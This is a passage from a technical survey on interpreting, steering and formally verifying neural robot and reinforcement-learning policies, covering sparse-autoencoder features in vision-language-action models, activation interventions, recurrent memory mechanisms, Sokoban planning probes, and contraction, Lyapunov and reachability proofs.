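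The dictionary helps because a network can represent more quantities than it has activations. With two activations, for example, it could represent three events as directions 120 degrees apart. Each activation responds to more than one event, but a dictionary with three entries can separate the events. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* uses a dictionary of 16,384 features for a layer of 4,096 activations in OpenVLA, a VLA with seven billion parameters. About 50 of the features are active at once.

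An autoencoder's reconstruction always loses some information, which the policy may need. Grant and colleagues averaged the 50 action tokens of π0.5 before passing them through an autoencoder, then put the reconstruction back into the policy. The reconstruction kept over 95 per cent of the variance, but the policy's success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) labelled a sample of features by hand as general or memorised, then trained a classifier to sort the rest. General features activate for an event, such as a grasp, across many different episodes. The large majority of features were memorised, meaning that they respond to particular training demonstrations. Fine-tuning on small datasets increased memorisation, while larger and more varied datasets produced more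 general features.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* attributes this finding to Swann and colleagues' method, which averaged all the tokens of a frame into one vector. The paper's own method, MIND, gives each token a separate code. It names a feature only if a concept from a fixed list is true at least 90 per cent of the times the feature is active, and the name must also hold on new episodes. In OpenVLA, at most 59 of the 16,384 features in a dictionary have names that hold in new starting positions. This is under 0.4 per cent, no higher than the share of general features that the paper says Swann and colleagues found in OpenVLA (fewer than one in 200). The disagreement remains open because the two shares measure different things: an unnamed feature may represent something that isn't on the list.

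### Changing the features

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) changed single neurons, which requires no autoencoder. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a fixed vector to its token, and they interpreted that vector by finding the words it makes most likely. They picked groups of 10 or 20 neurons associated with words like "fast" or "slow" and held them at a constant value while OpenVLA carried out ten long LIBERO tasks. On average, the arm moved 27.7 per cent farther with the "fast" group than with the "slow" group, but the effect ranged from almost none to very large depending on the setting. Neurons associated with "up" had about twelve times as much effect in late layers as in early ones.

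In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) pushed activations along the directions of probes that distinguish successful runs from failures. This raised π0.5's average success rate on 15 altered LIBERO tasks from 44.4 to 66.2 per cent. Pushing away from "failure" didn't always help, so they had to find the sign of the push by trial for each task. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, also studies directions of this kind. According to Grant and colleagues, its linear controller can change which object π0.5 picks up.

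MIND includes the most careful check of individual features. It holds one feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while a simulated robot runs, and measures how often the arm moves in the direction the feature is named for. In OpenVLA, this rate rose from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent for 12 of 14 movements. Other features held at the same multiple, and random vectors of the same size, raised it by at most 8 percentage points. This is good evidence that these features can drive the arm, although the test used values outside the normal range and only six to eight starting positions per group of tasks.

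In π0.5, the same test moved the arm the opposite way. A feature named for movement along +x cut the share of steps in that direction from 36 to 6 per cent; with random features, it was 48 per cent. The feature's name was accurate, since all nine features that the researchers compared with the policy's gradient predicted their movement with over 90 per cent precision. An auditor who had seen only those predictions would therefore have expected the opposite effect. Supervised probes also pointed the wrong way. The example with 2p − q shows how this can happen, though the cause in π0.5 may be different.

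### Replaying one task during another

Grant and colleagues recorded a VLA's activations during task A, then started it on task B in a different scene. At every step, they replaced its activations entirely with those from the same step of task A. They compared the arm's resulting actions with its normal actions in each task, leaving out steps where the two comparisons gave nearly equal results.

| Model | Episodes | Success at task B | Steps closer to task A |
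|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% |

Random vectors of the same size gave 45.5 per cent in 200 episodes with π0.5, about chance level. The last two models are therefore not far above chance. For X-VLA, 60 per cent of the steps were near-ties, so its figure applies to fewer than half of the steps.

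A fine-tuned π0.5 on a physical UR10e arm gave similar results. The arm carried out the recorded task in all 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, but in only one of 48 trials with random vectors. When the experimenters moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy contains motor programs tied to fixed places in the workspace. For π0.5, the replay is weak evidence of this. They overwrote the outputs of the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, and the policy computes its actions from the last layer's output, so the replay is almost the same as playing back the recorded actions. A policy that tracked objects perfectly would produce the same result, because the recording would contain the right movements for the object's old position. Without the replay, the physical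 arm did go to the moved object.

The experiment also doesn't show that π0.5 stores a movement in memory, since the recording supplies the timing. A better test would overwrite the activations for a single block and then let the policy continue normally. If it returns to task B at the next observation, it has stored nothing. If it continues with task A, the analyst can return the arm and objects to their earlier positions to see whether the changed scene was what kept it on that task.

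### Following features through time

Some of these studies track when features turn on and off, but the tracking method can itself add memory. Swann and colleagues use a Schmitt trigger, which counts a feature as active once it exceeds 0.1 and keeps counting it until it falls to exactly zero. A feature that reaches 0.2 for one step and then stays at 0.05 for the next 40 therefore counts as active for 41 steps. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same measures, among others, to compare VLAs with models that also predict future images. An analyst should repeat such counts with a single threshold before drawing conclusions about how long a feature lasts.

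MIND's failure monitor keeps running averages of each feature over 4, 16 and 64 frames, and tracks how often the feature switches on and off. Removing this history lowered its AUROC from 0.89 to 0.81 on one group of OpenVLA tasks and from 0.92 to 0.79 on another. The order and duration of the features therefore help to predict failure, but the monitor stores this history, not the policy. On π0.5 in simulation, the monitor caught 99 per cent of failures, compared with 95 per cent for one that used all the activations. On the physical robot, neither monitor was clearly better than chance in the main test.

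MIND's explanations deserve more caution than its alarms. If no feature for "bowl grasped" activates, the explanation is that the policy didn't represent a grasp. But a feature can be labelled with a concept even if it is active for only 5 per cent of the moments when the concept is true, so its inactivity is weak evidence. The explanations identified the correct failure type for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures.

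Rapid changes in the features seem to matter. Grant and colleagues trained some autoencoders with an extra term that made the features at neighbouring moments almost identical. The reconstructions kept at least 97 per cent of the variance in three of the models, but success fell in all of them. The term probably removed the differences between stages of a task, such as approaching an object and gripping it.

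These experiments mostly show what a policy represents at a given moment and whether changing that representation affects the next action. None of them tests memory, which would require giving a policy two different histories and the same current input. The VLAs that MIND monitors receive only the current camera image, the instruction and, in some cases, joint readings. If a feature stays on for 50 frames in such a policy, the network is recomputing it each time it receives an image, not storing it, and the feature stays on because the scene keeps activating it.

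An easy way to check this is to record the observations from a run and feed them back in a random order, keeping each frame's original noise. If every feature keeps its original value on every frame, the network's output doesn't depend on the past, and any rhythm or persistence comes from the robot and its surroundings. The analyst then has to study the closed loop, and the joint state must include any actions in the current block that the robot hasn't executed yet.

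## Testing whether the proposed mechanism causes the behaviour

Two policies can choose the same actions in every recorded run and still work differently inside. A fixed-point search, a frequency response or a probe can suggest how a policy works, but confirming it requires intervening on that particular policy.

### How much trained networks differ

If training always led to the same mechanism, analysts could study one network and apply the result to every other network trained on the same task. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, found some evidence that it does. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, with different architectures, sizes and starting weights. For the task of storing three bits, they drew a graph of each network's fixed points, with links showing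 where the state goes when it starts close to each point. The graphs were very similar across architectures, although the paths of the states had different shapes. However, the comparison works only for networks with the same number of fixed points, so they discarded the networks with an unusual number (fewer than 10 per cent), which were the most likely to work differently.

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, found much more variety, even among two-neuron networks. They trained 10,000 of them to move from the state (1, 0) to (0, 1) in 10 units of time. Some had a fixed point near the target, some had a limit cycle near it, and in others the state passed through the target before decaying to zero. All of these reached the target at time 10, so the difference shows only if the simulation continues past that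 point.

Among larger networks that compared the sizes of two pulses, some stored the first pulse with slow points and others with limit cycles. Both kinds performed well under training conditions. With larger pulses and longer delays, the output of a network with limit cycles began to oscillate. Turner and colleagues think their choice of tasks and the unfamiliar inputs explain why they found more variety than Maheswaranathan and colleagues. *Exploring weight initialization, diversity of solutions, and degradation in recurrent neural networks* (2019) describes a similar split in a very simple task, computing the logical AND of two inputs. One network settles at a fixed point for either answer, while another oscillates when the answer is no.

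Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, used more than 35,000 networks and some simpler models to study what determines whether a network develops slow points or a limit cycle. In their simplest task, a network must keep its output at zero for a set delay and then raise it to one. Both mechanisms did this equally well, but after the trial, networks with slow points came to rest while those with limit cycles repeated the whole sequence. High learning rates and a short extra period after the response both favoured limit cycles. In a simplified model, the highest learning rate that works with slow points is inversely proportional to the delay raised to a power between 4 and 5, so doubling the delay lowers it 16- to 32-fold. One network switched from slow points to a limit cycle during training.

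*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,400 networks on four tasks. Harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more similar but their weights more different. Larger networks and constraints on the weights made both more similar. This suggests that a finding about the type of dynamics may carry over from one trained policy to another, but a list of important connections probably won't. The dynamics can still vary in part, as in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), where the neurons behind one rhythm stayed largely independent of the others in every training run, but the relations among three other rhythms changed from run to run.

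Agreement across many training runs can reflect what ordinary training favours rather than what the task requires. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained 40 networks to add up one of two noisy inputs, depending on a cue. All of them stored the running total along lines of fixed points, whatever their starting weights. They then trained another network with a penalty for activity that could linearly predict an ordinary network's activity, and it solved the task with oscillations. On the three-bit task, networks trained this way stored the bits without fixed-point attractors. A developer who adds an unusual term to the training objective could therefore get a different mechanism from the one the 40 networks shared.

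### Deleting or weakening a connection

Deleting a connection shows whether a behaviour depends on it but not why, as the Khepera deletions illustrated. Before the test, the analyst should write down which behaviours they expect to fail and which they expect to survive. If a connection maintains a memory, deleting it should spoil turns that come two seconds after a cue, but not turns made while the cue is still present. If both get worse, the deletion may have damaged the policy more generally.

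For comparison, the analyst deletes randomly chosen connections with the same total weight. *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (2026), which removes couplings between patterns of activity in 64-unit networks, reports the damage both in total and per unit of coupling removed. These measures can rank deletions differently. For example, a deletion that removed 5 units of weight and raised the error by 10 per cent would do more total damage than one that removed 1 unit and raised it by 4 per cent, but only half as much per unit. In the paper's three tasks, the couplings that were safe to remove depended on the task and on the trained network, and none was safe in every case.

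A deletion can also have no effect because another part of the network compensates. Suppose two units p and q both store a left turn as 1, and the action is tanh(3(p + q)). With both units, the action is almost exactly 1. Deleting either one lowers it only to 0.995, so an analyst who tests them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Deleting both reduces the action to zero.

As with the Khepera, weakening a connection in small steps would be more informative than deleting it. Lowering the bistable neuron's self-connection from 2 towards 1 should narrow the hysteresis but leave the memory permanent. Below 1, the memory should fade. General damage is unlikely to make the memory switch from permanent to fading at a weight of exactly 1.

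### Pushing the hidden state

Adding a vector to the hidden state during a run tests whether the vector's direction affects the behaviour. The analyst first predicts which action will change and for how long. Vectors of the same length in random directions serve as the control.

The directions in which the state varies most may be the wrong ones to push. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied linear networks that must reproduce a number after a delay. Networks optimised for small weights hold the number in one persistent direction. Networks optimised for low activity keep it small during the delay and amplify it just in time, through a series of directions. A chain of three values shows the effect:

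a(t+1) = 0

b(t+1) = 10 a(t)

y(t+1) = 10 b(t)

If a starts at 0.01 and the others at zero, b becomes 0.1 and then the output y becomes 1. The output accounts for 99 per cent of the total squared activity, yet adding 0.01 to a at the start doubles the final output, while adding 0.01 to y at the start doesn't change the final output. Qian and Pehlevan also found that the low-activity networks were the most sensitive to noise. In such a policy, even random pushes could change the behaviour a lot, so the control is essential.

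A push can also take the policy to states it never otherwise visits, as with the VLA features held above their recorded range. Its response there is weak evidence about normal operation. A simple check is to compare the distance from the pushed state to the nearest recorded state with the usual distance between neighbouring recorded states.

### Steering a Sokoban agent

Two research groups have run such tests on recurrent agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agents have three LSTM layers, whose cells follow the layout of the board and update three times before each move. The agents have no built-in model of the game to plan with.

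In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the cell state at each square. One probe predicts whether the agent will step onto the square later, and from which direction. Another predicts whether the agent will push a box off the square, and which way.

Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares of the short route, and its direction for the desired movement at the start of the long route. They predicted that the agent would solve the level by the long route. As a control, they used random directions of similar length.

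| Layer | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure is an average over five sets of directions, tested on 200 levels. The random directions worked surprisingly often. For the agent's route, their success rates averaged around 30 per cent, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points. A spread this wide requires at least one of the five random sets to have succeeded in about 60 per cent of levels or more. Some disturbances of the short route may therefore divert the agent whatever they represent. Five random sets are too few to measure how common this is. The result for boxes in the third layer is the most convincing, because random directions rarely worked there.

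Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used a more precise push on difficult levels. For a probe with weights p, they made the smallest change to the state h that raises the probe's score p·h to a chosen value α:

h(new) = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / |p|²

They also set the scores for the other directions to zero. The probe for box movements had an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100 (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms), and pushing along it changed the movement as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases. The probe for the agent's own movements scored 72.3, but pushing along it worked in only 7.1 per cent of cases. As in the VLAs, a fairly good probe score didn't guarantee an effect on behaviour.

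These results seem to conflict with those of Bush and colleagues, who found the agent's route easier to change than a box's. This may be because Bush and colleagues built levels that the agent could solve by either route, whereas on a difficult level, the box movements probably leave the agent little choice about where to walk. Some box pushes also failed because they would have made the level unsolvable. Counting success in any of the three alternative directions raises the figure for boxes from 49.3 to 82.5 per cent.

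Taufeeque and colleagues found that strong pushes could make the agent act randomly, while weak ones might not change its plan. When they stopped pushing it towards a worse plan, it usually formed a better one and followed it. The agent seems to keep revising its plan as it plays, so a brief push can fail even if the probe has found the right direction.

The pushes are good evidence that the agents have a plan and use it, but they don't show how the agents find it. Bush and colleagues think the process resembles a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the agent compares the values of several plans, though they have low confidence in this result. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) looks for the algorithm in the convolutional kernels, the small sets of weights that connect neighbouring squares, and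 in how the activations change over time. An explanation at that level would let an analyst predict the effect of deleting a given kernel.

### Transplanting a state from another run

Copying the hidden state from one run into another tests whether it contains the information that distinguishes the runs. If a robot stores its next turn in the hidden state, copying the state from a left-turn run into a right-turn run should make the robot turn left. The best control is a state from a different right-turn run, which should not change the turn. A random vector is a poor control because it may disrupt the policy just because it is unlike any normal state.

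A transplanted state that is normal in one run can still be wrong for another. If the first robot was standing on its left foot and the second is standing on its right, the transplant could make the second robot stumble, even if the state has nothing to do with turning. The analyst should therefore match the two robots' posture and gait phase. A transplant also copies everything in the state. Copying only some directions of the state, as in the limit-cycle injection test on maze agents, narrows down where the information is.

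Resetting a policy's hidden state is equivalent to transplanting the state from the start of a run. OpenAI used resets to test whether a robot hand's policy was learning about the cube while handling it. The policy was an LSTM trained in simulations with varying physics, including the size and mass of the cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes 10,000 simulated trials of up to 50 cube flips each. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and the time gradually fell to about 4 seconds. OpenAI predicted that resetting the hidden state would make the policy slow again until it had relearned the physics. Resets after the 10th and 30th flips made the next flip slower, and flip times then fell again.

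The slowdown after resetting the memory mid-trial was much smaller than the slowdown at the start of a trial. OpenAI attributes this to the position of the cube, which is random at the start but already favourable by the time of the reset. Comparing the first flip with later ones would therefore exaggerate the importance of the memory. OpenAI averaged the times only over trials that reached 50 flips, because difficult simulations would otherwise drop out early and make the policy appear to improve.

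However, a reset erases the whole hidden state, which the policy might also use to keep track of what its fingers are doing. Losing that information could slow the next flip, even if the policy had learned nothing about the cube. OpenAI did find information about the cube in the hidden state. Small networks could predict from it whether the cube was larger or smaller than average with over 80 per cent accuracy, but their accuracy for its mass was only 50 to 60 per cent.

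A transplant would test whether the policy uses the information about size. If it does, transplanting a state from a run with a large cube while the hand is flipping a small cube should slow the hand down, but transplanting a state from a run with another small cube should not. Both runs should have the same mass and gravity, and the fingers should be in similar positions.

### Running a simple model in place of the network

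If a policy works like a machine with a few states, that machine should be able to perform the same task. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Greydanus and Fern (2018) built such machines for policies that play Atari games. They used autoencoders to round the hidden states and observations to a limited set of codes, then recorded the transitions between codes and merged equivalent states. In one case, three memory states and ten observation codes were enough to play Pong perfectly.

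This shows that perfect Pong needs very little memory, but not that the original network worked the same way. Two states are equivalent if every possible sequence of later observations leads to the same actions from both. Merging equivalent states therefore removes internal differences that don't affect behaviour. Two networks that behave identically through different mechanisms reduce to the same minimal machine if the analyst uses the same observation codes for both.

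In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) raised the related objection that merging can combine states with different meanings. They start with the unmerged machine and simplify it in ways that preserve the policy's main decision points. The simplified machine is easier to interpret, but it still needs testing against the network.

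Similar scores are weak evidence that a machine and a network work alike. If they choose the same action at 99 per cent of steps, and disagreements are independent, the chance that they agree throughout a 500-step game is 0.7 per cent. They may therefore soon face different situations and still earn the same score. A better test is to make the same change to both and compare what they do next. For example, the analyst switches the machine from state 2 to state 3, replaces the network's hidden state with one that has code 3, and checks whether the machine's next actions predict the network's.

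Useful controls are a machine with the same number of states but shuffled transitions, and a single-state machine, which has no memory. If the single-state machine plays equally well, the game doesn't require the memory that the larger machine supposedly explains. The analyst should also count how often the larger machine reaches a combination of state and observation that never occurred in the recordings, since its response there is arbitrary.

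Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared recurrent networks with ideal agents that make the best possible use of their observations. They trained the networks on many randomly drawn tasks, so that each network had to learn about the current task as it went along. Predicting the tosses of a biased coin is a simple example. If every bias is equally likely in advance, the ideal prediction for heads is

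(heads + 1) / (tosses + 2)

After three heads in four tosses, this gives 0.67. The ideal agent needs to store only the counts of heads and tails. Mikulik and colleagues learned a translation between the states of the two kinds of agent and found that one could approximately simulate the other.

Matching the network's internal states to those of the proposed mechanism is stronger evidence than matching predictions, because it also covers what happens between observations and predictions. But a flexible translation between the two sets of states can compute part of the mechanism itself, so it helps to fit one to an untrained network as a baseline. A match also shows only that the states correspond. To test whether the network uses them, an analyst could take a network that has seen three heads in four tosses and replace its state with one from a run with one head in four. If the network uses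 the state as proposed, its predicted probability of heads should fall from 0.67 to 0.33, then rise to 0.43 after another head.

### A filter or a switch: an invented example

Imagine a simulated cart that sees a lamp flash on its left or right, reaches a junction 25 steps later and should turn towards the side of the flash. It has 64 hidden units. In the recordings, an analyst finds a direction along which the hidden state jumps from 0 to +1.9 after a left flash, or to −1.9 after a right flash, and stays there until the junction. The cart turns left if this value, h, is positive. Two hypotheses fit:

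Filter: h(t+1) = 0.999 h(t) + u(t)

Switch: h(t+1) = 2 tanh(h(t)) + u(t)

The input u is +1.92 or −1.92 at the moment of the flash and 0 afterwards. The filter forgets with a time constant of about 1,000 steps, so h falls only from 1.92 to 1.87 before the junction. The switch stays at its attractor near 1.92. The recordings keep one decimal place, so both hypotheses reproduce every recorded value. The analyst writes down what each predicts after a left flash:

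| Intervention | Filter | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the self-connection | h drops to 0 and the cart forgets the flash | The same |
| Copy the state from a right-flash run | Turns right | Turns right |
| Weaken the self-connection by 10% from the start | h is 0.13 at the junction; turns left | h is 1.68 at the junction; turns left |
| Push h once by −1.2 | h stays near 0.7; turns left | h returns to 1.9; turns left |
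| Push h twice by −1.2, ten steps apart | h ends near −0.5; turns right | h returns to 1.9; turns left |

Deletion and transplantation can't separate the filter hypothesis from the switch hypothesis, because under both the cart stores the flash in h and needs the self-connection to keep it there. Weakening the connection or pushing once separates them only if the analyst measures h as well as watching the cart. Pushing twice separates them by the cart's turn alone, because a filter adds the two pushes together, whereas a switch recovers from the first push before the second arrives.

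As a control, the analyst pushes the state twice, each time by 1.2 in a random direction. With 64 hidden units, a random direction typically overlaps with the direction of h by about 1/√64, or 0.125, so each push moves h by only about 0.15. That is too little to change the turn under either hypothesis. If the cart often turns right anyway, the pushes are disrupting something else.

A weakness of the double push is that it takes h to 0.7, which never occurs in the recordings. Adding noise is an alternative. *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021) reports that noise causes different errors in different memory mechanisms. If each memory has its own fixed point, noise can move the state into the wrong basin of attraction. If the network has a single fixed point, noise pushes the state off the correct slow path.

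If noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 enters h at every step, it accumulates in the filter and reaches a standard deviation of about 1.0 by the junction. The cart then turns the wrong way in about 3 per cent of runs, so the analyst should see about six wrong turns in 200 runs. In the switch, each disturbance dies out within a few steps, so wrong turns almost never happen and the analyst should see none in 200 runs.

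If the cart turns left after the double push and makes no wrong turns under noise, the filter hypothesis is wrong, but h may still not be a switch with two fixed points. The state could follow one limit cycle after a left flash and another after a right flash, moving only in the 63 directions that leave h unchanged. To check, the analyst can hold the observation constant and see whether the whole state stops changing.

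## Proving limits on the dynamics and building policies that can be checked

Experiments on a policy cover only the situations the analyst tries. If a robot recovers from 20,400 random pushes without a failure, its failure rate for such pushes could still be as high as about 1 in 6,800 (at 95 per cent confidence), and the rate could be higher under rarer conditions. A proof covers every state and input in a stated region, including ones nobody would think to test. But it requires equations for everything it covers, and it doesn't apply outside the region.

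### Proving that a policy forgets

Suppose two copies of a policy receive the same observations but start from different hidden states. If the difference d between the states is tiny, one step turns it into Jd, where J is the Jacobian. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. If the norm of J is at most ρ < 1 everywhere in the region, each step shrinks a tiny difference to at most ρ times its previous size.

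For a large difference, draw a straight line between the two states and cut it into tiny pieces. Each piece shrinks to at most ρ times its length, so the new states are at most ρ times as far apart as the old ones. After t steps,

distance ≤ ρᵗ × initial distance

If ρ is below 1, the policy is contracting, provided that the region contains the line segment between any two of its states and the state never leaves the region.

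For example, take a neuron with a self-connection of 0.9:

x(t+1) = 0.9 tanh x(t) + u(t)

The neuron's Jacobian is 0.9(1 − tanh²x), which is never above 0.9. Since 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 0.01, the gap between any two starting states shrinks to less than 1 per cent of its original size in 44 steps, as long as both receive the same inputs. The neuron therefore can't be bistable, because two attractors under the same constant input would stay apart forever.

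The proof uses the norm of the Jacobian because eigenvalues can be misleading when the Jacobian changes from step to step, as the maze agents' loops showed. The norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms, but no such bound holds in general for eigenvalues.

The norm can also exceed 1 even when every deviation eventually fades. In the earlier example of temporary growth, x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 2y(t) and y(t+1) = 0.9y(t), it is about 2.3. Measuring y in units 100 times smaller changes the coefficient 2 to 0.02 and lowers the norm to about 0.91. In the original units, a deviation then stays below 100 × 0.91ᵗ times its initial size. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines contraction with an extra factor of this kind, called the overshoot. The proven overshoot in this example is 100, but deviations actually grow at most about eightfold.

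A contraction proof for a policy rules out hysteresis in the policy alone. If a sensor measures the speed of a wheel that the neuron drives, and feeds back 1.1 times the neuron's output, the closed loop is

x(t+1) = 0.9 tanh x(t) + 1.1 tanh x(t) = 2 tanh x(t)

This is the bistable neuron described earlier, with attractors at +1.92 and −1.92. The robot can therefore store which way it was going even though its network's memory provably fades.

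### Lyapunov functions for the closed loop

A Lyapunov function assigns a number V to each joint state of the policy and environment. V is zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere, and it falls with every step. If such a function exists, the system can't cycle forever or settle at any other point in the region where V keeps falling.

The robot that kept a running total h of its distance s from a target followed

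s(t+1) = 0.5 s(t) − 0.1 h(t)

h(t+1) = s(t) + h(t)

The obvious candidate, s² + h², fails. From s = 0 and h = 1, it rises from 1 to 1.01 in one step. But

V = 10s² + 5sh + h²

works. Substituting the update rule gives exactly 0.6V after each step. V is never negative because it equals (h + 2.5s)² + 3.75s².

This function also bounds how far the robot can stray. If the robot starts on target with h = 1, V starts at 1 and never exceeds it, so s can't exceed 0.52. This bound is correct but about three times the actual maximum, which is about 0.17.

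For larger systems, a computer can search for a polynomial V and prove that it is positive and falls by writing the relevant expressions as sums of squares, as above. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025) extended this approach to recurrent networks in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*. Since tanh isn't a polynomial, they introduced functions that resemble common smooth activations but can be described by polynomial equations and inequalities. They also simplified the search for starting states that provably lie in the resting point's basin of attraction. A system may be stable even if the search finds no V, because the right function may have a form that the search didn't include.

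### Reachable sets

Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states, calculates a set that contains every state the robot could be in one step later, and repeats this for a chosen number of steps. If none of these sets includes a collision, the robot can't collide within those steps. The calculation can also run backwards from a collision to find the starting states that could lead to it.

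The simplest sets are boxes, with a separate range for each variable. In the example above, if s and h both start between −1 and 1, the next s lies within ±0.6 and the next h within ±2. After ten steps, this method gives a range of ±8.5 for h, while the true range is ±0.24. The real system settles, but the box keeps growing because it includes combinations of s and h that can't occur together.

Other shapes reduce the error by tracking how the variables are related. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, which combine continuous ranges with on/off choices, so they can represent a set made of several separate pieces. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early reachability methods for neural networks often had large errors of this sort. The survey still describes reachability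 as one of the more scalable approaches, and several established software packages now support neural networks.

### Verifying policies with memory

The easiest property to verify concerns a single decision. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) gives the example of a robot with a laser scanner that must never choose "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, even with limited sensor noise. A solver takes the network and the negation of this property as constraints, and either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists. The check does not cover what happens after the decision.

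Memory makes even this single-step check harder. The same observation can lead to different actions from different hidden states, so the proof has to cover every hidden state that the policy might reach. Checking every conceivable hidden state could produce counterexamples that never occur in practice, but narrowing the set of states requires analyzing the policy in closed loop with its environment.

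One way to prove limits on a policy's dynamics is to encode each ReLU's on/off setting as a yes/no variable in a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). A layer of 128 ReLUs over 50 time steps needs 6,400 of these variables, and in the worst case the solver has to consider every combination of their values. *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that MILP encodings don't scale to large networks and exclude activations that they can't represent exactly. Methods that calculate bounds for the network and the environment separately handle larger networks, but they have to translate between two kinds of description.

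*Closing the Loop* instead uses branch and bound, which splits the region wherever the bounds are too loose. Suppose the goal is to prove that x² − x stays below 0.6 when x is between 0 and 1. Bounding x² and −x separately gives a maximum of 1, so the proof fails. Splitting at x = 0.5 gives maxima of 0.25 and 0.5 for the two halves, so the proof succeeds. However, the number of pieces can grow quickly with the number of variables. The method is for neural feedback systems in general, not specifically for policies with memory.

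*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) verifies agents with memory that interact with an uncertain environment in a closed loop. It uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which can express properties such as "the robot always stays off the stairs". One of its methods propagates bounds through time, but these can be loose enough to cause false alarms. The other uses an exact MILP encoding, which avoids these false alarms and is more efficient than earlier MILP methods for recurrent networks. However, the number of yes/no variables still grows with the size of the network and the length of the run.

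*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why two earlier approaches to verifying recurrent policies have been hard to scale. The first converts the network into a finite-state machine by dividing its hidden state into cells. With ten intervals per variable, four hidden variables give 10,000 cells and 128 give 10¹²⁸. The second works backwards from unsafe states to find the states that can lead to them. It assumes a fully known, deterministic environment, and the sets of states it must track become unmanageable on long runs.

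The paper concludes that current methods can't effectively verify recurrent policies in reinforcement learning. This seems too broad, given the exact method published a year earlier, but it's probably fair for large policies in environments without reliable equations. The paper proposes probabilistic verification, which gives a weaker guarantee than a proof that covers every state because it leaves some chance of error.

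A walking robot combines most of these difficulties. The quadruped policy of Rush and colleagues has 256 recurrent state variables, and a proof about the robot's balance would need to cover those variables as well as the body, the motors and every way a foot could hit the ground.

### Building stability into the policy

Instead of verifying a policy after training, a designer can restrict training to policies that are stable by construction. Barbara and colleagues' Youla-REN does this with three parts:

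1. A base controller that already keeps the system stable.
2. An observer, which is a model that predicts the next measurement.
3. A contracting recurrent network, called a recurrent equilibrium network (REN), which receives the difference between measurement and prediction and adds a correction to the base controller's action.

A linear system shows why the network reacts only to this difference, the "surprise". Suppose the system follows x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t) + w(t), where w is a disturbance. The observer uses the same equation without w, since it can't predict the disturbance. Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

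e(t+1) = a e(t) + w(t)

The action u cancels out, so the network's correction doesn't affect its own future input. Adding the network therefore creates no new feedback loop that could become unstable.

In a nonlinear system, this cancellation can fail. Barbara and colleagues give an example in which the system, the observer and the learned part each contract separately:

system: x(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| + u(t) + w(t)

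observer: x̂(t+1) = 0.5|x̂(t)| + u(t)

action: u(t) = min(2.5 − 5(x(t) − x̂(t)), 0)

The equations set the reference signal to zero. With no disturbance, every starting point leads to the same behaviour. With a constant disturbance of w = 2, the closed loop has two attractors, even though each of its three parts is contracting. Starting from x = 0 and x̂ = −1, the system settles at −1.44. Starting from x = −1 and x̂ = 0, it cycles through about −9.3, 6.3 and −0.9.

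Barbara and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this case. Once the effect of the starting states has faded, any two runs stay within a distance proportional to the disturbance. Full contraction holds for linear systems and for systems whose state the policy can measure perfectly, provided the equations are exact.

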